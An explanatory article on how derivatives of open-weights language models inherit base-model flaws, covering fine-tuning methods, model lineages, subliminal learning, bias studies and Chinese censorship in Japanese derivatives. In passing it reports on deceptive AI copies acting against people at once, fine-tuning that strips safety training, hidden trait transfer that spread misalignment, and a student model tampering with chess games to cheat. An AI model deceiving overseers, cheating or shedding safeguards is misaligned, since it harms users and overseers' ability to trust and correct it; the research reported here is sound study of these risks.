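# How fine-tuned derivatives inherit the flaws of open-weights base models

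## Base models, derivatives and the argument about open release

The developer of an open-weights language model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and change it. Most new language models start from such a release, since modifying an existing model costs far less than training one from scratch. The released model is the base model, and every modified version is a derivative. A derivative can inherit faults from its base, such as a bias against some group of people, erratic output on certain odd strings of text, or even a behaviour that somebody planted on purpose. Critics of open release argue that one flawed model can therefore put the same fault into thousands of products that nobody can trace or repair.

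### Weights, pretraining and post-training

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion of them. A tokenizer cuts text into units called tokens, and the model uses them to return a probability for each token that might come next.

In pretraining, the weights start at random values and a training program corrects them against an enormous body of text. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the program computes the average loss

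L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σ log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

where θ stands for all the weights together and p_θ is the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. A confident wrong guess makes the loss large. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over the whole body of text. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, call such training self-supervised, because the text itself supplies the right answers and nobody has to label anything. They also point out what follows for anyone who wants to understand the result: training induces the model's behaviour, and no engineer constructs it piece by piece. A developer who learns of a bias cannot look up the line that causes it and delete it.

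A model that has had only this treatment is "pretrained-only". It continues text but does not dependably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Post-training adds these behaviours by training the same weights further on instructions with good answers, people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and requests that the model should decline. Developers often publish both versions, and either can serve as a base. Someone who builds on the post-trained version may inherit faults from both stages.

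### What a download permits

Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, defines open foundation models as those whose components, especially the weights, others may use, study, modify and build on. The usual alternative is access through an API, an interface through which customers send text to a model on the provider's machines. This lets the provider replace the model quickly and, as Partnership on AI notes, control and monitor its use.

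A commercial system usually includes more than the weights. The provider may run a second model that screens requests and checks answers, and may keep logs that show abuse. Anyone who has the weights can trivially disable or bypass such add-on safeguards, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), so a protection that is meant to last after release has to be built into the weights and survive deliberate retraining. Such protections often don't survive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists undoing earlier safety training among the things a malicious user can do by fine-tuning, and CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* counts thousands of variants already available without the original guardrails.

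The best-known worry about open release is that people can remove a model's safeguards. Inheritance raises nearly the opposite worry, that some traits remain after people modify the model.

### Ways to make a derivative

The most thorough way to adapt a base model is full fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training the model's finished weights on a smaller dataset, such as medical questions with answers. Every weight may change, so the new model has weights θ₀ + Δ, where θ₀ is the base model's weights and Δ is the change from the extra training. The architecture (the layout of the function) stays the same, and the tokenizer and its vocabulary usually do too.

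To make an adapter, the developer freezes the base weights θ₀ and trains a small set of added weights that work alongside them. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common kind of adapter, the addition to a weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, about 0.4 per cent as many. The adapter does nothing without its base, and removing it restores the base exactly. A developer can also add BA to W permanently and publish the sum, in which case the file looks like any other fine-tuned model.

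Merging needs no further training. Somebody combines the weights of two or more existing models, in the simplest case by a weighted average. Suppose both parents are fine-tuned versions of one base, with weights θ₀ + Δ₁ and θ₀ + Δ₂. A merge that gives the first parent a share α and the second the rest has the weights

α(θ₀ + Δ₁) + (1 − α)(θ₀ + Δ₂) = θ₀ + αΔ₁ + (1 − α)Δ₂.

When two models fine-tuned from the same base are merged by averaging their weights, the base's weights carry over in full, while each model's own changes shrink. The merged model is therefore still a derivative of that base, although this arithmetic alone doesn't determine how it behaves.

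Quantization aims only to make a model run on cheaper hardware. It stores each weight at lower precision, for instance in 4 bits instead of 16. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so quantization rounds each weight to the nearest one available on a suitable scale, and the file shrinks to roughly a quarter of its original size. Rounding changes all the weights slightly, but the purpose is to preserve the model's behaviour, so a successful quantization also preserves its flaws.

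In distillation, a developer collects the outputs of one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to produce similar outputs. This can look like fine-tuning from outside, but no weights pass from teacher to student. The two may differ in size and architecture, and the teacher may be a closed model available only through an API. The student can pick up faults that appear in the teacher's outputs, but its weights come from whatever model the developer started with. If that was an open-weights release, the student is a derivative of that release, not of the teacher.

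### The Granite 3.1 family

These methods can be applied one after another, and a model's lineage is the chain of models it descends from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced lineages across Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, which then held 1.86 million models. They relied on tags in which uploaders declare a model's parent and the method used to derive the model from it.

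One of the families Laufer and colleagues describe descends from Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. It contains the base model and 146 derivatives, many of them from open-source developers. Eighteen of the derivatives come directly from the base, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by quantization. Only two of these eighteen, both fine-tuned, have derivatives of their own, and one has many more than the other. The family had reached five generations when the researchers took their snapshot.

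IBM's base model has 146 derivatives. Eighteen were made directly from it, and the other 128 all descend from one or other of two fine-tuned models among those eighteen. A flaw in the base can reach all 146 derivatives, while a flaw that first arose in one of the two fine-tuned models can reach only that model's descendants. "Base" is therefore a relative term, since the maker of a fourth-generation model may never have handled IBM's file. The thirteen quantizations have no descendants, which fits the wider pattern in the data. Quantizations and adapters seldom have descendants, and merges are the rarest kind of derivative.

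The tree shows only descent, and only where somebody declared it. Laufer and colleagues compared traits from metadata and documentation, such as a model's licence, languages and task. They did not compare the models' answers, although they write of inheritance and mutation. Granite is also not a large family. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and some lineages in the data of Laufer and colleagues run to nearly 40 generations.

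### Early statements of the worry

The best-known early statement that derivatives inherit flaws is older than most of these model families. In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues coined the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. They described two tendencies. The first was emergence, in which training produces behaviour that nobody designed. They called the second homogenization, because almost all the leading language systems of the day were adaptations of a few models such as BERT and T5. An improvement to one of those models would benefit everything built on it, but they warned in their abstract that "the defects of the foundation model are inherited by all the adapted models downstream". They wrote of "single points of failure". The combination of the two tendencies troubled them most, since developers everywhere were building on models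 whose flaws they did not yet know how to find.

Elsewhere in the same work, Bommasani and colleagues write more cautiously that all AI systems "might inherit" the biases of a few models. Whether "are inherited" or "might inherit" is more accurate is an empirical question, which they did not set out to answer in those passages. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), a follow-up on hiring-style decisions and other shared systems, says that systemic failures could follow if a whole field builds on one or a few models and if those models' idiosyncrasies show up pervasively downstream.

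Evan Hubinger, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), had argued in 2020 for a more drastic version. He expected future advanced AI systems to be very similar, largely because of cost. Training the first such system would take vastly more computing power than running it, so its owner would deploy many copies and fine-tune them for new uses. Most other organizations would find it cheaper to buy or license a copy than to train a rival, and those that did compete would imitate a method already known to work. Hubinger concluded that the systems would probably all be aligned to about the same degree, or all misaligned. He therefore thought it critical that the first system be aligned. If it was deceptive and its makers didn't notice, its copies and successors might wait and act against people at the same moment, with no smaller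 incident beforehand as a warning.

A reader objected that similar algorithms do not lead to similar alignment, because developers would fine-tune on very different data for different tasks, and alignment might depend heavily on that step. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters only up to a point, because a little further training of a sufficiently general system only selects which task it does and leaves its underlying aims unchanged. He admitted considerable uncertainty about the kind of system he had in mind. They disagreed about how much a modest amount of further training can change a base model, which researchers can test on present-day models.

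Hubinger and Bommasani and colleagues did not limit the worry to open weights, since a company can license a closed model to a thousand customers. The Chinese government's cybersecurity standards body, TC260, also started with reuse in general. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) has an entry for "security flaw transmission caused by model reuse". TC260 reasoned that developers commonly build applications by re-engineering or fine-tuning foundation models, so a security flaw in the foundation model will carry risk to the models downstream. It listed the entry under cyberspace risks, but the two technical countermeasures it proposed for those risks, protecting running models from tampering and safeguarding sensitive data, do not deal with reuse.

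A second version, published in September 2025, tied the problem to open release. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read it as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weights models, including the risk that a base model's defects spread and are amplified as users fine-tune and deploy it. The document is not binding. It calls for stronger assessment of how flaws propagate from foundation and open-source models, a technical remedy that Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

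### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument against open release on these grounds runs as follows.

1. One base model has many derivatives in use.
2. Those derivatives keep the base model's flaws.
3. The shared flaws can cause harm in many systems together.
4. Nobody can identify all the derivatives.
5. Nobody can recall them, that is, find the copies and derivatives, tell the people who operate them, and get the models withdrawn, repaired or replaced.

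Therefore, open release spreads a flaw beyond recall.

The first three premises concern the spread of the flaw and the damage it can do. They could also be true of a closed model if its provider let customers fine-tune it and many did. The last two set open release apart. The provider of a closed model holds the only copies, knows which customers have a fine-tuned version, and can switch off every version. A developer who has published weights holds one copy among an unknown number. Premise 5 also goes beyond premise 4, because even with a complete list of derivatives, the original developer would depend on each operator to stop using the old file.

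## What counts as inheritance, and why fine-tuning leaves so much unchanged

According to premise 2, derivatives inherit their base model's flaws. A derivative inherits a trait if it has the trait because its base had it, and would lack the trait if its developer had done the same fine-tuning on a base without it. Finding the same flaw in a base and its derivative therefore isn't enough to establish inheritance, because the derivative could have picked it up somewhere else.

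### Measuring inheritance against a control

This definition amounts to a recipe for an experiment. A researcher takes two base models that differ only in the flaw, fine-tunes both on the same data with the same settings, and tests both results on the same prompts. The model made from the clean base is the control. If P is the rate at which the flawed parent shows the flaw, D the derivative's rate and C the control's rate, the share of the flaw that the derivative retains is

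R = (D − C) / (P − C).

The ratio is an illustration, not an established measure. If a parent gives biased answers to 80 per cent of the test prompts, its derivative to 52 per cent and the control to 10 per cent, then R = 42/70 = 0.6, and the derivative has kept three-fifths of the flaw. A tester without a control would divide 52 by 80 and report 65 per cent, attributing to the parent biased answers that the fine-tuning data would have produced anyway. This error grows as the derivative's rate falls. At a rate of 10 per cent, the tester would still report that an eighth of the flaw had survived, although R would be zero.

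R exceeds 1 when fine-tuning amplifies the parent's behavior. It becomes useless when P and C are close, because the denominator approaches zero. Each value of R also describes only one base and one course of fine-tuning, so R can differ widely between two derivatives of the same release.

It is hard to get a clean base, a model that matches the parent except for the flaw. Nobody has a copy of Qwen that was pretrained identically but lacks one particular bias. Researchers come closest when they plant the flaw themselves, because they can use the unmodified original as the clean base. Another company's model is a much weaker control because it also differs from the parent in data, architecture and post-training.

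The control also helps separate inherited flaws from flaws that only look inherited. Fine-tuning can create a flaw that the base never had. One example is "emergent misalignment", which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) discusses as background. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow task makes a model misbehave across many others. A control with the same training would misbehave about as often, so D − C would be close to zero. D − C would also be close to zero if fine-tuning removed a stereotype and the new data, drawn from similar web text, taught it again.

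Unrelated models can also resemble each other, because developers pretrain them on much the same text. If a tester used one such model as the control for another, C would be about as high as P. The tester could not then rely on the ratio, even if the derivative had taken its flaw from its parent.

### What fine-tuning does to the weights

When a developer starts to fine-tune a base with weights θ₀, the change Δ is zero. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) ensures this by filling the matrix A with random numbers and B with zeros, so that the product BA adds nothing at first. A derivative therefore starts out identical to its base and keeps every flaw that training doesn't change.

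The adapter's rank is the number of columns in B, which is also the number of rows in A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 adapter trains 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78 per cent of the matrix's 16.8 million. The adapter can still change every entry in W, because the product BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix that is added to it. The rank limits how varied the change can be. For any input, the adapter can add only a mixture of the same sixteen directions to the matrix's 4,096-dimensional output. Hu and colleagues guessed that useful adaptations need few directions, and found that for GPT-3 a rank of one or two could be enough.

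Full fine-tuning has no such limit, and yet flaws can survive it too. The more general reason lies in the loss, which the training program computes only on the fine-tuning examples. Let g be the direction in which the weights must move to make the right answer to a training example more likely, and let h be the direction that makes the flawed answer to some other prompt more likely. After one small step of size η along g, the log-probability of the flawed answer changes by approximately

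η · (g · h).

If g and h are nearly perpendicular, g · h is close to zero and the flaw barely changes. A developer who trains on medical questions supplies no examples of judging job applicants by name, so the loss neither rewards fairer judgements nor penalises changes to the old behaviour. But the model uses many of the same weights for both tasks, so g · h is rarely exactly zero, and behaviour outside the training data can get better or worse.

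A small change in weights can also cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose a model is choosing between refusing and answering, and its internal score for refusing is 1 lower than its score for answering. It then refuses 27 per cent of the time. If fine-tuning raises the refusal score by 2 relative to the answer score, the model refuses 73 per cent of the time. The rest of the reply changes too, because each word depends on those before it.

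*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, an adapter with only thirteen trainable numbers, 26 bytes in all. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers that it found itself. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 76 to 91 per cent correct. The size of that gain depends heavily on the test set-up, since in another comparison in the same paper the model scored 88.2 per cent before this training. But on AMC23, a set of harder competition problems, training the thirteen numbers raised the score from 30.0 to 54.5 per cent.

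Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written solutions, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. Morris and colleagues suggest that a written solution contains much irrelevant detail that the model must also absorb, while a reward carries little information but nearly all of it is relevant. They also mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. In that case, the thirteen numbers mostly made an existing ability easier to access.

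*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's weights unchanged, even when developers let it update all of them. This is consistent with fine-tuning being a light adjustment, but the number of unchanged weights can't show how much of the base model's behaviour survives. Researchers have to test the models or examine their internals to find that out.

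### Evidence that fine-tuning is shallow

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of how fine-tuning affects models' internals. The researchers pretrained small models to count letters in artificial strings, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned them to count b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could answer correctly by counting a's as before and adding one.

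Models trained in small steps seem to have done much the same. When Jain and colleagues deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the models could count a's again and got worse at the new task. The researchers called the removable part a "wrapper" around the old ability. But in a related set of models with hand-built abilities, larger training steps combined with data that lacked the shortcut did change the internal computation.

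They then studied models that write simple children's stories. Pretraining had taught these models to include plot twists, and fine-tuning taught them to stop. The two most successful attempts reduced twists to 12 per cent of stories, the same rate as a control model whose pretraining had contained none. The researchers then trained all of them to write twists. After 30 steps, the two fine-tuned models included twists in 56 and 44 per cent of stories, against 31 per cent for the control. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 75 and 81 per cent, against 81 per cent for the control. Some of the old ability had therefore survived fine-tuning, though it only gave the models a head start. These models were tiny by present standards, and the study is best read as a demonstration that a derivative can stop showing a trait and still carry much of the machinery for it.

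*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that pretraining should be especially hard to overwrite because there is so much more of it. The paper treats a model as a text compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in few bits. Suppose a model has learned a large dataset of size N₁, standing for pretraining, and a small one of size N₂, standing for safety training. If the model is then trained on a little unrelated data, its fit to the small dataset deteriorates faster than its fit to the large one, by a factor on the order of N₁/N₂. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches further under the same pull.

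Their theorem assumes the model learns all three datasets together, but developers train on them one after another, so the experiments matter more. In the first, Ji and colleagues saved Llama models at three points during fine-tuning and trained each saved version on another's answers. In all 27 comparisons, moving back towards the pretrained model gave a lower training loss than moving forward. Some gaps were clear, such as 0.159 against 0.202, and others negligible, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

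In their second experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training started safest and lost their safety fastest, before the decline levelled off. The researchers interpret this as a rebound towards pretrained behaviour, and found it stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But the unsafe answers also directly taught the models to be unsafe, so a falling safety score alone isn't enough to tell a rebound from ordinary learning.

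If they are right, a derivative should keep traits from pretraining more reliably than traits from post-training. Fine-tuning a chat model might then preserve the biases of its pretraining text but remove its refusals. The loss of refusals is well supported. Ji and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning even on harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model something completely new, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it only rearranges what is already there. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to predict the outputs of a small neural network that turns four numbers into four others. Because they had generated the network with random weights, no pretraining text could have contained its function. Before fine-tuning, only 3 of the model's 3,000 answers had the right format. After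 50,000 examples, its predictions accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the correct outputs for inputs that were not in the training data. The adapter used for fine-tuning had a rank of just 32 and modified only part of each layer.

So how deeply fine-tuning changes a model depends largely on what the data train it to do. A developer who knows about a flaw and trains against it with thousands of examples may change the model a good deal, but most people who download a base model are training it for some other purpose and have no such examples.

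### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects them

Reinforcement learning has become the main way to train models to reason through mathematics and code. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Since the model learns from its own attempts, it might never learn to do anything its base couldn't already do. If so, the base would determine which behaviours a derivative is capable of, and training would only change how often each one appears.

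Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models beat their bases with one attempt, but the bases overtook them with many. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. When the researchers checked solutions by hand, 24 of the 25 hardest school problems that the base model solved had at least one solution with valid reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain the result on those problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made good solutions more frequent but had added no new kinds and had lost some. Distillation from a stronger teacher, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve.

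*What Broke & Why* (2026) found the same result in a smaller test. Each model had 64 attempts at each of 30 problems. The base model solved 20, and the trained model solved 19 of those 20 and no others.

Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems its base could not. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning widens the range of problems a model can solve when applied directly to a model partway through pretraining, but only sharpens existing habits when it follows the usual supervised fine-tuning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher scores at both one attempt and 256 attempts for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. But its method gives the model guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond its limit, so some of the new reasoning may have come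 from the teacher. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) lists ProRL, a recipe that combines longer training, a wide variety of tasks and other changes, among the evidence that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that both camps are right about different starting points. The experiment used three small models and two simple operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. Qu taught the models each operation separately until they performed it almost perfectly, then used reinforcement learning to teach them sequences of two to four operations. Two of the models never produced a correct sequence, so they earned no reward and learned nothing. The third, Gemma, rose from zero to 48 per cent on the test problems. Its logs record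 that before reinforcement learning it had solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those few successes were enough to start the process.

Qu showed one of the failed models, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 worked examples of sequences before applying reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then raised its success rate on a single attempt from 6 to 45 per cent, and the share of problems it could solve at least once in 64 attempts from 18 to 48 per cent. Training therefore did more than make the model favour solutions it could already find, but it needed a few of those solutions to start from. These were toy tasks, and mathematics or programming may not divide so neatly into separate skills.

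All of this work measured abilities rather than flaws, but the mechanism should apply to both. A bad habit that a base model shows once in a thousand answers can become common if it happens to earn reward, which would push R above 1. A habit that never appears during training earns neither reward nor penalty, so reinforcement learning does nothing directly to remove it.

### Subliminal learning

The traits discussed so far pass from parent to derivative through the weights. A trait can also pass between siblings (two derivatives of the same base) through training data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this effect and described it in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Nature published the peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026.

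In the main experiment, the researchers instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the replies that consisted entirely of numbers in a strict format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on these lists and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was. They trained a second student, the control, on numbers from a teacher with no instruction about animals. Nature's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that the student named its teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for the control.

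Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student in this way. Students became misaligned after training on numbers from a misaligned teacher, even though Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Code and written-out mathematical reasoning also carried traits. The researchers searched the data for signs of the traits, both by hand and with other language models, but could not reliably find any.

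By the definition given earlier, this isn't inheritance from the base, because the student's base had no special preference for owls. But the effect depended heavily on a shared base. Numbers from a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano transferred the teacher's preference to a student built on the same model, but not to one built on Qwen2.5. Transfer also failed between most pairs of different GPT models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

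Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are. A simplified version takes a few lines. Let both start at θ₀, and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + εΔ, with ε small. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by approximately εJΔ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηεJᵀJΔ. To see whether this is a move towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

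Δᵀ(ηεJᵀJΔ) = ηε|JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whether the input is a question about owls or a list of numbers. If the student starts from different weights, a different matrix replaces one of the two J's, so the expression is no longer a square and can have either sign.

The theorem covers a single small step and does not predict how strong the trait will be after thousands of steps. It also applies to a teacher whose weights have changed. In the owl experiment, an instruction changed the teacher's behaviour but not its weights, so the theorem fits that case only by analogy.

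*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) fills some of this gap. As a model processes text, it represents each token by a long list of numbers, its activations, and adding a fixed "steering vector" to that list can shift the model's behaviour. An instruction to love cats acted much like such a vector. When Blank and colleagues cancelled the vector while the teacher was writing its numbers, the students picked up almost none of the preference. Without this intervention, the student learned a similar vector, and cancelling that one removed more than half of the trait. The same concept corresponds to different vectors in different models, which would explain why a student usually doesn't pick up the trait when its base model differs from the teacher's.

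Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues called it fragile because it grew and then shrank as the rank of the LoRA adapter increased, and vanished under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the instruction placed before each conversation. A Qwen student with a rank-32 adapter named the wolf in 50 per cent of its answers with the instruction it had seen in training, and in 13 per cent without it. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a small research model, so adapters can't be the whole explanation.

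### Transfer between different base models

Tang and colleagues also showed that traits can pass between models that do not share a starting point. They used families of small models that differ in controlled ways, and compared each student with a matched control trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. Traits passed between models with different starting weights, pretraining text, sizes and architectures, but the effect was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students showed more of the trait than any control did, and the median gain among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 points. Some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models took so much training that the student's general command of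 language suffered.

The same gap appears in larger models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen and a Llama student on one million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one run.

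Ordinary prose is one of two kinds of training data that narrow the gap. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a Gemma model answered open-ended questions under instructions to express love for a subject such as Catholicism or New York City. Qwen, OLMo and smaller Gemma models trained on the answers picked up the same preference, even after heavy filtering to remove any mention of the subject. Prose can convey an attitude through tone and choice of topic, so this may be closer to learning from similar data than to picking up a signal that works only between models with the same base.

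The other kind is the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token, which developers often use when they distil a large model into a smaller one. Using these probabilities, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and no consistent advantage for pairs with the same base. Much of the transfer came through the probabilities of the animal names themselves, which the student could learn from even when no animal appeared in the text.

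The traits in most of these experiments are trivial, but more complicated ones can also pass between models, at least between siblings. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student from the same base on number sequences the teacher had generated. The student replied in French to 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. In another test, the teacher strongly tended to cheat at chess by tampering with the game. A student trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model and at most 7.3 per cent for students of control teachers.

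A developer could therefore fine-tune a clean copy of a base model on text from a flawed sibling and end up with the sibling's flaw. A record of which weights descend from which would not show where the flaw came from.

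## Inherited dispositions: bias and political censorship

A disposition is a stable tendency that a model shows across many prompts, such as a bias in its judgements or a habit of refusing certain questions. Dispositions can spread from a base model to its derivatives without anyone intending it. For example, a Japanese company that adapts a Chinese model may pass on Beijing's position on Taiwan to its customers, even though the company has no wish to promote that position and the Chinese developer was only complying with the rules of its home market.

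### Swapping the instruction data

An assistant could pick up a bias in pretraining or from the instruction data used afterwards. Earlier work had found stronger biases in instruction-tuned models than in their base models, so the instruction data seemed to be the source. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by swapping instruction datasets between OLMo-7B and T5-11B, two models whose makers had published their training data and methods. OLMo is usually tuned on Tulu-2, and T5 on Flan. The researchers fine-tuned each model on each dataset with three random seeds, producing twelve models to compare.

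They tested 32 cognitive biases, most of them errors of judgement familiar from human psychology. In a test for anchoring, for example, the neutral prompt asks the model how much it would allocate to some purpose. The other prompt first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. If the model gives a higher answer after seeing that number, it gets a positive score. Scores run from −1 to 1, and zero means no consistent bias.

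Models that shared a base had more similar bias scores than models that shared an instruction dataset, which suggests that the instruction data was not the main source of bias. The silhouette score, which approaches 1 when the members of each group closely resemble one another and differ from those of other groups, was 0.104 when the models were grouped by base, 0.028 when grouped by dataset, and 0.014 when grouped at random. The pattern also held in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had made, so the LoRA adapters in the main experiment don't explain it.

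A score of 0.104 still means the groups overlap heavily. The base mattered more than the dataset, but much of the variation came from other sources, including chance. When Itzhak and colleagues retrained OLMo on its own instruction data and averaged the results over three seeds, the bias scores had a correlation of only 0.49 with those of the version its makers had released. OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and pretraining text, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the text.

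Fine-tuning can also bring out biases that the base models barely showed. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds believable, OLMo scored 0.04 before fine-tuning and T5 scored −0.03. After their usual fine-tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the researchers swapped the two models' fine-tuning datasets, most of the OLMo models still scored negative and most of the T5 models still scored positive. Each base had a leaning that fine-tuning brought out, and testing only the base models would not have revealed it. This isn't strictly inheritance, because neither base had much of the bias to pass on.

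### Pretraining text about AI

Itzhak and colleagues had to use existing base models, but Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) had the resources to pretrain their own. For *Alignment Pretraining*, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and varied only what the text said about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other. This design comes close to providing the matched pair of base models that a proper test of inheritance needs.

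The researchers then gave the models questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. Filtering reduced this to 31 per cent, stories of bad AI raised it to 51 per cent, and stories of good AI reduced it to 9 per cent. The stories had covered the same scenarios as these questions. On questions about other scenarios, the good stories still reduced the rate, from 40 per cent to 6 per cent, but the bad ones made no difference.

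All the models then went through identical post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. Afterwards, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, and the model pretrained with the good stories did so 9 per cent of the time. The gap had narrowed from 36 points to 25, so most of the difference from pretraining remained, although the later figures come from tests with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

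But the bad stories had no such lasting effect. After post-training, the model trained on them was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a tendency more easily when it is prominent early on, and report that other ways of adding such stories did cause a lasting increase in misalignment. They also note that their post-training data dealt mainly with dangerous requests and toxic language, whereas the test questions concerned deception and the pursuit of power, so the data did little to change the models' answers.

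These are multiple-choice answers from fairly small models, and they may not predict what a model would do as a working agent.

### Chinese censorship in Japanese derivatives

Political censorship is easier to trace than a cognitive bias, because people can recognize it and few models from outside China have it. Since August 2023, China has required public AI services to uphold "socialist core values". A technical standard from February 2024 requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and at most 5 per cent of a set that it is supposed to answer. These rules cover public services inside China, but Chinese companies also publish model weights that anyone abroad can use.

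Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, found 19 Japanese derivatives of Qwen and DeepSeek models, from six companies, by the end of July 2025. Some appeared as "domestic base models" in projects backed by Japan's economy ministry. The researchers took 300 questions on topics such as the Communist Party, Taiwan and Xinjiang from a test set published by a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University. They asked the questions in Chinese to 17 Chinese models, four Japanese derivatives of Qwen and four Llama models, and counted answers with stock phrases such as "I cannot answer" or "As an AI language model".

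The Chinese models refused or hedged in 40.7 per cent of their answers, the Japanese derivatives in 11.7 per cent and the Llama models in 5.8 per cent. The derivatives' average is misleading because they varied widely. One refused or hedged in 35.7 per cent of its answers and another in 11 per cent, while the other two almost never did. One derivative answered a question about Taiwan by citing the constitution of the People's Republic and declaring the island an inseparable part of China.

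All four derivatives had received further pretraining on Japanese text, so that step alone can't explain why only two of them lost the behavior. The difference might come from their starting models, since some of the 19 derivatives began from pretrained-only Qwen models and others from post-trained ones, but Ito and Takaguchi did not name the four they tested. They also had no control, such as a Llama model with the same Japanese training.

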